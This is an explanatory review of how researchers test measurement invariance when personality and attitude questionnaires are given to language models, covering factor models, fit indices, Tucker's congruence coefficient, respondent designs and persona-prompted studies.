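# Measurement invariance of psychological tests across language model families, sizes and training stages

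## Measurement invariance and how it is tested

A test has measurement invariance across a set of groups when respondents with the same level of the measured attribute give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists developed the idea to decide whether a questionnaire supports comparisons between human groups, such as men and women or people from different countries. The same problem arises now that researchers give personality inventories, attitude surveys and ability tests to language models and compare their scores.

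Suppose two language models complete a caution scale by rating statements such as "I check a claim before I repeat it" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Model A averages 3.3 and model B averages 3.9. These averages alone can't show whether model B is more cautious or whether the two are equally cautious and the statements work differently in model B, for instance because its training rewarded agreement with anything that sounds responsible.

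Psychologists call an attribute like caution a construct, which means that researchers can't observe it directly and infer it from responses. The test's statements are called items. The groups compared can be the base and post-trained versions of one model, small and large models, or different model families. A base model has been pretrained on text but not yet trained as an assistant, and a post-trained model has had further training to follow instructions or satisfy preferences. A model family consists of models from one developer that share much of their data, architecture or training method, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models. In all these comparisons, the test measures the model itself. When models are instead used to rate texts, "invariance" means agreement between raters. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different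 developers score the same company earnings calls and found a mean rank correlation of only .52.

### The definition and the factor model

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate it for language models. A test X is invariant with respect to a group g if

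F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

for every response and every level of the construct. Here ξ (xi) is the respondent's level of the construct and F is the cumulative distribution function of the responses. In words: for someone who already knows how cautious a respondent is, the group label adds no information about the answers.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes scores comparable but does not require them to be equal. Invariance for one grouping also does not guarantee invariance for a finer one. Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not once a researcher also splits each sex by age. Similarly, a scale could work the same way in two developers' models taken as wholes but differently in the base and post-trained versions within each.

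Sühr and colleagues give a reason to doubt invariance between models, which is that developers train them to different degrees on different material. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on legal questions would raise a model's average, but hardly anyone would call that a gain in general intelligence. This argument rests on plausibility and involves no invariance test between models. I think it is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that scores are comparable, though it doesn't show how large the distortion would be.

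Since nobody observes ξ, researchers test the definition through a model of how ξ produces answers. The simplest is the linear factor model, with one equation per item:

x = τ + λξ + ε

The response is x. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected response when ξ is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is the change in the expected response for each unit of ξ, and the residual ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the response to that item, including noise. If the items work differently in two groups, then τ, λ or the behaviour of ε must differ between the groups.

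Now the caution scale again. Let both models have the same level of caution, ξ = 1, and let the items have a loading of .8 in both. The intercept is 2.5 in model A and 3.1 in model B. The expected responses are

Model A: 2.5 + .8 × 1 = 3.3

Model B: 3.1 + .8 × 1 = 3.9

The whole gap of .6 comes from the intercepts. A researcher who scored model B with model A's intercept would get ξ = (3.9 − 2.5) / .8 = 1.75, which is .75 too high. The same mistake can also hide a real difference. If model B's caution were only .25, its expected response would be 3.1 + .8 × .25 = 3.3, the same as model A's, and the two models would look equally cautious even though model B is much less cautious.

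When loadings differ, two models with the same trait level ξ can get different scores, and the size and direction of this false gap depend on ξ. Suppose both models have an intercept of 2.5, but the loading is .8 in model A and .4 in model B. At ξ = 0 both score 2.5. At ξ = 1 they score 3.3 and 2.9, at ξ = 2 they score 4.1 and 3.3, and at ξ = −1 the order flips, with 1.7 for model A and 2.1 for model B. Unequal loadings also distort comparisons of change. A training method that added one unit of caution to each model would raise the item score by .8 in model A and .4 in model B, so it would look half as effective in model B.

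Sühr and colleagues report such a contrast between humans and GPT-4. An item about being inventive from the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire, had a loading on open-mindedness of .60 in a sample of 470 humans and .25 in 100 repeated runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness thus accounts for about 36% of the variance in the human answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The evidence is limited because the loadings come from separate principal component analyses, a simpler method related to factor analysis, with no formal test of the difference. The researchers also excluded 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. The comparison does not show whether GPT-4 differs from other models.

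### Four levels of invariance

Full equality of distributions is hard to satisfy, so researchers test a series of weaker conditions, each adding a constraint to the one before.

Configural invariance requires the same factor structure in every group, meaning the same number of latent variables with the same items tied to each. Leitgöb and colleagues describe the practical check as acceptable model fit in each group and standardised loadings above roughly .3 or .4. If it holds, a researcher can say that the caution items form one factor in both models, but this does not justify comparing the models' scores numerically. If it fails, the caution score may not measure the same thing in both models, and there is little point in running further invariance tests.

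Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings are equal across groups. A unit of the construct then has the same meaning in each group, so covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients can be compared. For example, researchers can test whether caution covaries with refusals of harmful requests as strongly in base models as in post-trained ones. Averages still can't be compared, because the intercepts may differ, as they did in the first calculation above.

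Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal intercepts, which makes it possible to compare means. Under the standard account, claims such as "model B is more cautious than model A" or "post-training made this model more agreeable" need this level of invariance. Meredith begins with a human example in which it fails. Eighty-six women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests, and a three-factor model with the same loadings for both sexes fitted well as long as a few tests could have sex differences of their own. When Meredith required the three factors to account for every difference and also equated the residual variances, the model fitted poorly (χ² = 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom, p = .002). One of the tests with its own sex difference was general information, where Meredith thinks the difference was almost surely due to the men's better education. Meredith suspects that most item bias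 arises in this way, when something other than the abilities of interest affects the score. For language models, the obvious candidate is what each developer put into the training data.

Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances, and methodologists disagree about whether it is necessary. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* skips this step because it does not affect how differences in latent means are interpreted and because most studies omit it. Wu, Li and Zumbo, writing in *Practical Assessment, Research & Evaluation*, call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs at all. Meredith argues for it when scores are used to make decisions. If an employer hires everyone above a cut-off and one group's scores are noisier, equally qualified people have different chances depending on their group. Similarly, if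 a developer released only models above some caution score, two equally cautious models could pass at different rates. For comparing average trait levels, scalar invariance seems to be enough.

### Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis

The standard method for testing these levels of invariance is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) tests whether data fit a factor structure that the researcher stated in advance, whereas exploratory factor analysis (EFA) finds a structure in the data. The multi-group version, which Jöreskog introduced in 1971, fits one structure to several groups at once. It needs many sets of answers from each group, including when the group is a language model, however the researcher defines a respondent in that case.

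For each group the factor model predicts the items' means and their covariances:

μ = τ + λα

Σ = λψλ′ + Θ

Here μ and Σ are the predicted means and covariances, α and ψ are the group's mean and variance on the construct, and Θ holds the residual variances. The software finds the parameters that bring these predictions closest to the observed values. The researcher first gives each group its own parameters (the configural model), then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the residual variances, and checks how much worse the fit gets at each step.

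The basic measure of misfit is χ² (chi-squared), which one compares with the model's degrees of freedom, the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. A significant rise in χ² from one step to the next counts against the added constraint. But with enough respondents even a trivial difference becomes significant, so researchers lean on other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model's excess misfit against that of a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

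CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of baseline − df of baseline)

The best possible value of the comparative fit index (CFI) is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and lower is better. Researchers commonly require a CFI of at least .90, or .95 under a stricter standard, and an RMSEA of at most .08. When moving from one level of invariance to the next, they usually accept the added constraint if CFI drops by no more than about .01.

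Two examples show the rule in use, though neither compares language models. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed responses from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to a 12-item scale of trust in scientists. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate survey respondents and then tested invariance between the simulated men and women.

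| Model | CFI, 68 countries and regions | RMSEA, 68 countries and regions | CFI, simulated men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .956 | .077 | .954 |
| Metric | .950 | .077 | .953 |
| Scalar | .921 | .090 | .932 |
| Strict | .870 | .106 | .931 |

In both cases, metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails under the .01 rule, with drops of .029 and .021. Yang and Ma reject scalar invariance, whereas *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports "limited evidence" for it, calls the fit acceptable, and counts its hypothesis of invariance as supported. Read alone, that last conclusion would mislead readers about whether the simulated men's and women's averages are comparable.

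The simulated data also show that the conclusion can depend on the choice of index. Between the configural and metric models, χ² rose from 1114.49 to 1151.36. This difference of 36.87 on 19 degrees of freedom is significant at the .01 level, so a strict χ² test would have rejected metric invariance, while CFI changed by only .001. Chen, whose recommendations many applied papers follow, pairs the CFI rule with limits on the change in RMSEA (.015) and in a third index, the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), which is the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. These indices can disagree with CFI, as in the 68-country data, where RMSEA rose by .013 at the scalar step, within its limit, but the change in CFI clearly exceeded its own. Applied papers also differ in the limits they quote. For SRMR at the scalar step, *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention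 to use technology-based exams* gives .015, while *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* gives .010 and adds that no consensus exists on the best indices or cut-offs. Because the .01 rule is a convention, a change in CFI of .009 or .012 does not support a strong conclusion.

When scalar invariance fails, researchers often settle for partial invariance. They keep the loadings and intercepts equal across groups for the items that behave alike, which serve as anchors, and let the rest vary. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, did this with American survey items about child-rearing. Black respondents still had higher average authoritarianism, but the gap shrank, so differences in how the items worked across groups explained part of the raw gap. Because these items have only a few response categories, the model uses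 thresholds instead of intercepts. Thresholds are the points on an underlying continuous scale at which a respondent moves from one category to the next. A language model that avoids the end points of a five-point scale would differ from others in its thresholds, whatever its level of the trait.

Yang and Ma could not get a partial model to converge, so they used alignment, a method that estimates group means by assuming that most parameters, though not all, are equal across groups. Only two of the four factors gave a usable solution. On the six items measuring those two factors, aligned and unaligned scores ranked the 68 countries almost identically (a rank correlation of .995), although 36 of them changed rank, typically by one place. In this case, a clear failure of scalar invariance barely changed the broad order but made exact ranks unreliable.

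The invariance of the anchor items in a partial invariance model is as much an assumption as a finding. In μ = τ + λα, adding a constant c to a group's mean α and subtracting λc from every intercept τ leaves every predicted item mean unchanged. Zheng points out that without at least one item whose parameters are equal across groups, nobody can separate a difference in group means from a shift in the items. If model B in the caution example scores .6 higher than model A on every item, and every loading is .8, a difference of .75 in caution would explain the scores perfectly, but so would a general readiness to agree. The scalar model will fit either way, because it can only detect shifts that are not proportional to the items' loadings. Passing a test of scalar invariance therefore does not rule out a bias that affects all items alike.

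Test designers can partly address this problem with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait ("I often answer before I have checked"). Caution lowers agreement with such an item, while a readiness to agree raises it, so the item helps distinguish the two. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. If half the items are reverse-keyed, a uniform shift of .6 toward agreement cancels out of the average, so the score looks normal even though every item's intercept has changed.

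Researchers who use item response theory, the family of models behind many ability tests, call the same problem differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when members of two groups who have the same level of the construct respond to it differently. In the factor model, an item shows DIF when its intercept or loading differs between the groups.

### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Many studies of language models stop short of multi-group CFA and report how similar two sets of loadings are. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ (phi). If aᵢ is the loading of item i on a factor in one group and bᵢ its loading on the matching factor in the other, then

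φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

This coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings. Researchers commonly treat .85 as the threshold for similar factors and .95 as the threshold for equivalent ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which presents a questionnaire written for language models, takes the .95 criterion from Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge. The coefficient is easy to compute and doesn't require a confirmatory model that fits, which is useful for long questionnaires because CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows.

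The coefficient φ is a cosine, however, so it ignores the overall size of the loadings. Suppose three items have loadings of (.8, .8, .8) in model A and (.4, .4, .4) in model B. The numerator is .96, the denominator is √(1.92 × .48) = .96, and φ = 1, which is usually read as showing that the factors are equivalent. But metric invariance fails on all three items, because each loading in model B is half the size, and a one-unit increase in caution changes model B's answers half as much. When all the loadings have the same sign, φ can also be high even if their patterns differ. Loadings of (.8, .6, .4) and (.4, .6, .8) put the items in opposite order of importance and still give φ = .86, above the threshold for similarity.

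φ also does not test invariance in the way multi-group CFA does. Leitgöb and colleagues make this criticism of an older practice, in which researchers rotated the factors of different groups to match as closely as possible. The procedure concerns only loadings and never tests the assumption of invariance. A high φ is best read as support for something close to configural invariance, and a low φ as a warning that the factors differ. The formula does not include intercepts, so Models A and B in the first calculation, which have the same caution and the same loadings, have a φ of exactly 1 despite a gap of .6 in their scores.

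## What counts as a respondent when the group is a language model

Factor analysis starts from the covariances between items, and items can covary only if respondents differ. In a human study, each person is one respondent, and the differences are those among a few hundred people. With a language model, what counts as a respondent is less obvious. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, point out that a model trained on the writing of many people could resemble that whole population or one average member of it, and that nobody can validate a questionnaire on one person.

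Researchers have created respondents in four ways. The choice determines what a factor means and which groups an invariance test can compare.

| One respondent is | What varies | What a factor describes | Groups that a test can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Developer, size, training, release date | Ways in which models differ from one another | Families, size bands, sets of base and post-trained models |
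| One sample of answers from a model | Chance in generating text, sampling settings, earlier answers in the same conversation | Answers that fluctuate together from sample to sample | Single models |
| A model under one persona prompt | The person described in the prompt | Differences between people as the model portrays them | Single models |
| An altered copy of a model | The prompt or training that altered the copy | Traits that shift together when someone changes the model | Single original models, such as a base model and its post-trained version |

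### The four designs in use

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, treated each of 80 models as one respondent. Instead of questionnaire items, they used 79 features of records of the models carrying out tasks such as programming and research, for example how often a model states a plan. They removed the estimated effects of the task and of the software that connects the model to its tools, averaged each feature over a model's runs, and found six factors in the averages. A feature could enter the analysis with as little as 10% of its remaining variance lying between models, and the averaging then discarded most of the rest. The factors therefore describe how models differ from one another, but not whether the same features rise and fall together across the runs of any one model. Zhao and colleagues checked the factors by leaving out each of 12 kinds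 of task in turn, which tests stability across tasks but not invariance across groups of models.

If each model counts as one respondent, a researcher can test whether caution items work alike in small and large models, provided there are enough of each. The same test can't compare model A with model B, because each supplies only one row of data.

Repeated samples from one language model can serve as the respondents. Peereboom and colleagues collected 401 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models, without personas, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They used the HEXACO-60, a 60-item measure of six personality traits, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every sample, which made factor analysis impossible. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory factor model for GPT-3.5 Turbo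 produced impossible factor correlations above 1, and the one for GPT-4 did not converge. In exploratory analyses of these two language models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Because the expected structure did not hold in each group, Peereboom and colleagues could not run a multi-group analysis and tested no level of invariance. The expected structure also fitted the human sample poorly (a CFI of .75), so the problem was not limited to the language models.

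Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits may not exist in these models. But their design could also miss a trait that does exist, because a trait that stays constant in a model adds nothing to the covariance between samples. For example, a very honest model would produce no honesty factor if it were equally honest in every sample. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that if a model is like an individual, its answers may not vary enough to estimate a latent structure.

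What counts as a respondent also depends on how the researcher asks the questions. Peereboom and colleagues put all the items in one prompt, so an early answer could influence later ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports 30 runs per item, with every item in a fresh conversation, so run 7 of one item and run 7 of another share only the model. Within a model, the expected covariance between items is therefore zero, and any factor in the data has to come from differences between the 25 models.

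Persona prompts produce much more variation. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) used 1,000 personas based on participants in a BBC personality survey. But this variation reflects differences between the people described, and the model may base it on very little of each description. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 31 models' answers with those of the 30 real people whose personas they had received. On an item about disliking change, a persona's average answer correlated at only .05 with that person's own answer, but at −.72 with a line in the prompt about how relevant the changes were to them. An invariance test between two persona-prompted models checks whether both turn the same descriptions into answers in the same way. If invariance holds, a difference in means shows that the models portray the same people differently, and doesn't measure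 how cautious either model is without a persona.

When the respondents are altered copies of one model, the variation between them comes from the model's own behaviour. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, altered three models with prompts or further training, usually to strengthen one trait at a time, and treated the resulting 73 to 89 versions of each model as its population. Researchers can then compare a base model with its post-trained version as two groups. The factors depend on which alterations the researchers chose, much as a human factor structure depends on whom a survey recruits.

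### Structure between models and within them

People who type fast tend to make fewer errors than people who type slowly, yet any one person makes more errors when typing faster. A correlation between individuals can thus have the opposite sign from the correlation within each of them. The same can happen with language models. Suppose three models answer two items under three personas:

| Model | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Mean |
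|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| C | (3, 5) | (4, 4) | (5, 3) | (4, 4) |

Within every model, a persona that scores one point higher on the first item scores one point lower on the second, so the correlation is −1. The three model means lie on a rising line, so they correlate at +1. Across all nine pairs the correlation is 0, because differences between models add +6 to the sum of the products of deviations from the overall mean (3 on both items), and differences within models add −6.

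Suppose the first item is "I check a claim before I repeat it" and the second is the reverse-keyed "I often answer before I have checked". A researcher who studies the personas of one model finds a caution factor, on which the first item loads positively and the second negatively. A researcher who uses one average per model finds a factor on which both items load positively, which looks like a general readiness to agree. A researcher who pools the personas from all the models finds no factor. All three calculations are correct, but the readiness to agree that separates models A, B and C doesn't exist as a dimension within any of them, because no model has a persona that scores higher than another of its personas on both items.

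The factor model shows when the two structures have to match. Write the answer of model m to item i under persona p as

xᵢₘₚ = τᵢₘ + λᵢξₘₚ

leaving out the residual. Averaging over personas gives τᵢₘ + λᵢαₘ, where αₘ is the model's mean on the construct. If the intercepts are the same in every model, the covariance of items i and j across model means is λᵢλⱼ × var(α), so the items have the same pattern of loadings between models as within them. If the intercepts differ, they can covary across models in any way at all, and this covariance mixes with the covariance due to the construct. In the example λ is 1 for the first item and −1 for the second, α is 0 in all three models, and both intercepts are 2 in model A, 3 in model B and 4 in model C. Metric invariance holds across the models and scalar invariance fails. The differences in intercepts that break scalar invariance when personas are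 the respondents are the whole factor when models are the respondents.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate positively across 56 models but negatively across humans.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, hold that a latent variable can cause differences between people without being a cause within any one person. Extraversion may explain why Ann's answers differ from Bob's, but it does not follow that Ann has a level of extraversion that would change her answers if it changed. To support a claim about Ann, a researcher has to include individual-level processes in the measurement model. The psychologist Peter Molenaar used the concept of ergodicity to make a related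 argument that structure between people matches structure within a person over time only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process is stable.

This weakens one of Peereboom and colleagues' arguments. They say that even if a model is like an individual, its scores for dark traits should correlate negatively with its scores for honesty and humility, as they do in humans. In GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were about +.41. But the human correlations (−.33 to −.57) describe differences between people, and the sign could differ across repeated answers from one person. The positive correlations are odd and may well come from a response habit, but they don't show that a trait is missing.

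Weinberger objects to the separation, arguing that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within subjects. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. Psychologists can rarely settle such a dispute by making a person more extraverted and seeing how their answers change. Researchers can run roughly this kind of experiment on a language model by training a copy to be more cautious and checking whether its answers to all the caution items change accordingly. The evidence would still be imperfect, because the training could change how the model uses a rating scale as well as how cautious it is.

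### Many items and few models

Researchers who use one respondent per model quickly run short of models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* analyses 240 items with 25 models. Under rules of thumb from human testing, it would need at least 100 models, or 1,200 at five respondents per item. Even if all the items were unrelated, a sample of 25 would show correlations stronger than ±.40 in roughly 1,400 of the 28,680 item pairs, and factor analysis can produce factors from these chance correlations.

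Repeating the questions does not add models, so the study gives each row of its data a weight of 1/15. Each half of the data has 375 rows (25 models with 15 runs each), and the weighting keeps the effective sample size at 25. The factors from runs 1 to 15 closely match those from runs 16 to 30 (φ ≥ .957), and an analysis of the model averages recovers them (φ ≥ .990). The study calls the analysis of averages its strongest single safeguard against overfitting to this pool of models. That seems too generous, because both checks use the same 25 models, and two items that happen to correlate in this pool will correlate in both halves and in the averages. The checks show that the noise between runs is small, but testing whether the factors depend on the pool requires changing it. The study also refits the factors without each developer's models in turn, which is more informative.

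Researchers can reduce the number of models they need by analysing fewer variables at once. Meyer and colleagues, who had 56 models and a 300-item inventory, based their main test on averages over dozens of items. Zhao and colleagues analysed 31 behavioural features separately from 48 linguistic ones, but still had fewer than three models per feature.

### Models that are not independent

Even the figure of 25 is too high. Twelve of those models come from four developers, and models from one developer often share training data and post-training methods. If same-developer models were exact copies of one another, the 25 models would amount to 17 respondents, one per developer. A standard correction from survey sampling covers the cases in between. For the precision of an average, n respondents in clusters of m, with a correlation of ρ within clusters, are worth

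n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eighty models from ten developers, eight from each, with a within-developer correlation of .5, would be worth 80 / 4.5, or about 18.

Similarity among models from the same family can also create factors. Suppose one developer rewards its models for stating plans and for checking their work. In a pool with many of that developer's models, the two habits will correlate even if they are unrelated among other developers' models. In Zhao and colleagues' data, almost every OpenAI model scores below average on the planning factor. Release date has a similar effect. Five of the six factors correlate with it, and the strongest correlation (−.68) is with the factor for writing as if working alongside the reader. Some features may load on the same factor because training methods changed them in the same years.

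Altered copies of one model are related by design. Hunter and colleagues found that further training shifts a model's traits in characteristic ways, whichever trait it targets, and they subtracted each method's average shift before looking for factors. The number of copies also mattered, since the 14 to 18 copies per model fine-tuned on examples of a stronger trait supported only one or two factors, while the full sets supported three or four. However, the full sets also mixed several methods of alteration.

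An invariance test between developers would show whether a factor reflects something more general than similarity among models from the same developer, but it needs many models from each developer. The pool of 25 includes only four models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, far too few to estimate the loadings of 240 items in either group.

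## Personality inventories and surveys answered by persona-prompted models

Persona prompts compensate for the small number of available models by having one model answer a questionnaire as several hundred different people. This provides enough responses for a factor analysis of that model alone. A researcher could therefore run a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis with GPT-4's personas as one group and Llama's as another. Most studies have instead compared each model with a human sample, and the early ones did not test invariance because the expected factor structure did not fit the models' answers.

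### The studies of 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), which has 12 items for each of five traits, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. Each model answered as 100 characters from PersonaChat, a dataset of short self-descriptions, such as that of a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. In one version, every item opened a new conversation, and in another, the model also received its earlier answers. They then extracted five principal components from each model's answers. In human data, the loadings form five blocks, one per trait, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the three models produced those blocks in either version.

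The models failed in different ways. GPT-4's loadings showed a limited tendency for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to take opposite signs, and some parts of the intended block structure appeared. GPT-3.5's loadings showed no recognisable structure, and Llama 2's grew larger when its earlier answers were included in the context. Sühr and colleagues plotted these patterns side by side but did not calculate φ between models, so the study does not establish how similar the three models were. They considered a multi-group CFA comparing Llama models with GPT models, but left it to future work because no model's data fitted the structure even within its own group.

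A five-factor model of all 60 items reached a CFI of at most .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2, compared with .71 for humans on a comparable inventory. A hundred respondents are few for 60 items, and small samples lower CFI even when the factor model is correct, so sample size may explain part of the shortfall. When each trait was modeled separately, the average CFI was .78 for GPT-4 and .79 for humans, both poor. GPT-4's main problem may therefore have been that its answers did not clearly separate the traits. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how closely a scale's items are related, was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have found no problem.

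Sühr and colleagues measured agreement with opposed items in a separate experiment, which used a different 50-item inventory and no personas. They recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. A consistent respondent scores roughly 0, and one who agrees strongly with everything scores 4. About a million human respondents averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored .6 and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than that of 89% of the humans, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The other two were far outside the normal range.

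These figures also bear on comparisons between models, though Sühr and colleagues did not use them that way. If the habit raises agreement equally on every item, it adds half the measured bias, or .3 for GPT-4 and .75 for Llama 2, to each item's score. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, Llama 2 would then score .45 higher than GPT-4 at the same level of the trait, so scalar invariance between the two models would fail.

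Peereboom and colleagues' confirmatory analyses of the HEXACO-60 failed on repeated samples without personas. To check whether their randomly drawn temperatures had distorted the data, they also collected another 401 sets of answers at each of ten fixed temperatures, but found no sensible structure at any of them. The exploratory analyses suggested five factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4. Two of GPT-4's factors contained only items that belong together, but each had very few items.

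*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* is the most useful early study for explaining these failures because it changed the personas while keeping the models and items the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the Big Five Inventory as 150 PersonaChat characters, and again as the 1,000 people from the BBC survey, described mostly by demographic facts such as age, sex and occupation. With the PersonaChat characters, GPT-4's loadings were close to the human ones on four traits, but all but one of its neuroticism loadings fell below .40. With the demographic descriptions, GPT-4's answers produced a covariance matrix that the software could not analyse, probably because the traits were almost indistinguishable. Most of GPT-3.5's loadings were below .50 with either kind of persona.

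GPT-3.5's answers under demographic personas had an RMSEA of .06, the same as the human value. However, good absolute fit can mean that there is little structure to fit, a problem psychometricians call the reliability paradox. Two items with loadings of .8 on one factor should correlate at .64, so a wrong structure leaves large errors. If the loadings are .3, the predicted correlation is only .09, and a structure can be completely wrong without missing any correlation by much. Relative indices such as CFI, and the related incremental fit index (IFI) that this study reports, are less affected.

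| Study and respondents | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues, PersonaChat characters (CFI) | .71 | GPT-4 .58, GPT-3.5 .36, Llama 2 .32 |
| Peereboom and colleagues, repeated samples (CFI) | .75 | No usable solution |
| *Limited Ability of LLMs*, PersonaChat characters (IFI) | .75 | GPT-3.5 .65, GPT-4 .64 |
| *Limited Ability of LLMs*, demographic personas (IFI) | .75 | GPT-3.5 .57, GPT-4 no solution |

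CFI was also below the usual .90 standard in all the human samples. Long personality inventories rarely meet this standard, because many items relate weakly to more than one trait. A CFI below .90 is therefore poor evidence against a language model. The evidence against these early models is that their CFIs were lower than those of the human samples and their items did not show the expected pattern of loadings. None of the studies tested metric or scalar invariance, either between models or between models and humans.

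### Five models and four different factor counts

*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) used a 44-item survey of how students motivate themselves and organise their learning, rather than a personality inventory. The survey's five scales are intrinsic value, self-efficacy, test anxiety, cognitive strategy use and self-regulation. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral Large each generated about 1,000 fictional students, with names, ages, countries and fields of study, and answered the survey for them. After data cleaning, 606 to 984 respondents per model remained.

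Vogelsmeier and colleagues used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, keeping those that account for more variance than factors from random data of the same size. It suggested four factors for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for Llama. These differences look like a failure of configural invariance across the five models, but the researchers did not test for one. The counts are also uncertain, because a second criterion for choosing the number of factors gave no clear answer for four of the models.

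The loadings are more informative than the number of factors. Claude's and Mistral's answers both yield five factors, but the reverse-keyed items load strongly in the opposite direction for Claude, as they should, while for Mistral they don't load on the same factor as the rest of their scale. Claude and Gemini differ in the number of factors but have rather similar structures. Both merge strategy use, intrinsic value and self-regulation into one broad factor of engagement with learning. Both also show unusual loadings for four items about rote learning, such as repeating facts before a test. In Claude's answers these items load with test anxiety, and in Gemini's three of the four load partly on a second factor. Again, nobody calculated φ between the two models, so the resemblance is judged only by inspection.

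Neither the original five-factor structure nor a four-factor alternative fitted any model's answers well. Under both, CFI ranged from .71 for Llama to .83 for GPT. The study had no human sample, and human answers to personality inventories can fit just as badly, as the table above shows. The poor fit is therefore less informative than how little it changed between five factors and four. The four-factor version merges strategy use with self-regulation, and if a model's answers barely separate those two, merging them does not worsen the fit.

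On the 7-point strategy scale, GPT's simulated students averaged 5.68 and Gemini's 4.61. Different factors underlie the two models' answers, so the averages may not measure the same thing, and the gap may not mean that GPT portrays more strategic learners. Each model also invented its own students. About 73% of Mistral's came from North America, compared with 40% of GPT's. A difference in factor structure could therefore come from how the models relate one answer to another or from which students they portrayed. Only giving every model the same personas would separate these explanations.

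### How much similarity chance produces

*Plausible but Not Valid* avoids this confound by prompting all 37 of its models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with descriptions of the same 100 Lithuanian employees. Each description gives the employee's gender, age, education, job, organisation and two ratings of recent changes at work. Each model answered 68 items in Lithuanian in a single call. The study then extracted three factors per questionnaire from each model's answers and used φ to compare them with the factors from 263 human employees.

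Interpreting those values requires knowing what φ would be if the model's factors were unrelated to the human ones. It would be above zero, because an exploratory analysis returns factors in arbitrary order and the researcher pairs each of the model's factors with the human factor it most resembles, which raises φ. For example, a test might have six items and two factors. In humans, factor A has loadings of .7 on items 1 to 3 and 0 on the rest, and factor B has the reverse. If a model has loadings of the same sizes assigned to items at random, there are 20 ways to choose the three items for its first factor. The better pairing gives a perfect φ of 1 in two of these cases and .67 in the other 18, so the average is .70.

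If the low loadings are .3 instead of 0, as happens when one general attitude influences answers to the whole questionnaire, the same 18 arrangements give a φ of .91, and the average rises to .92. Every random arrangement then passes the .85 threshold for similar factors.

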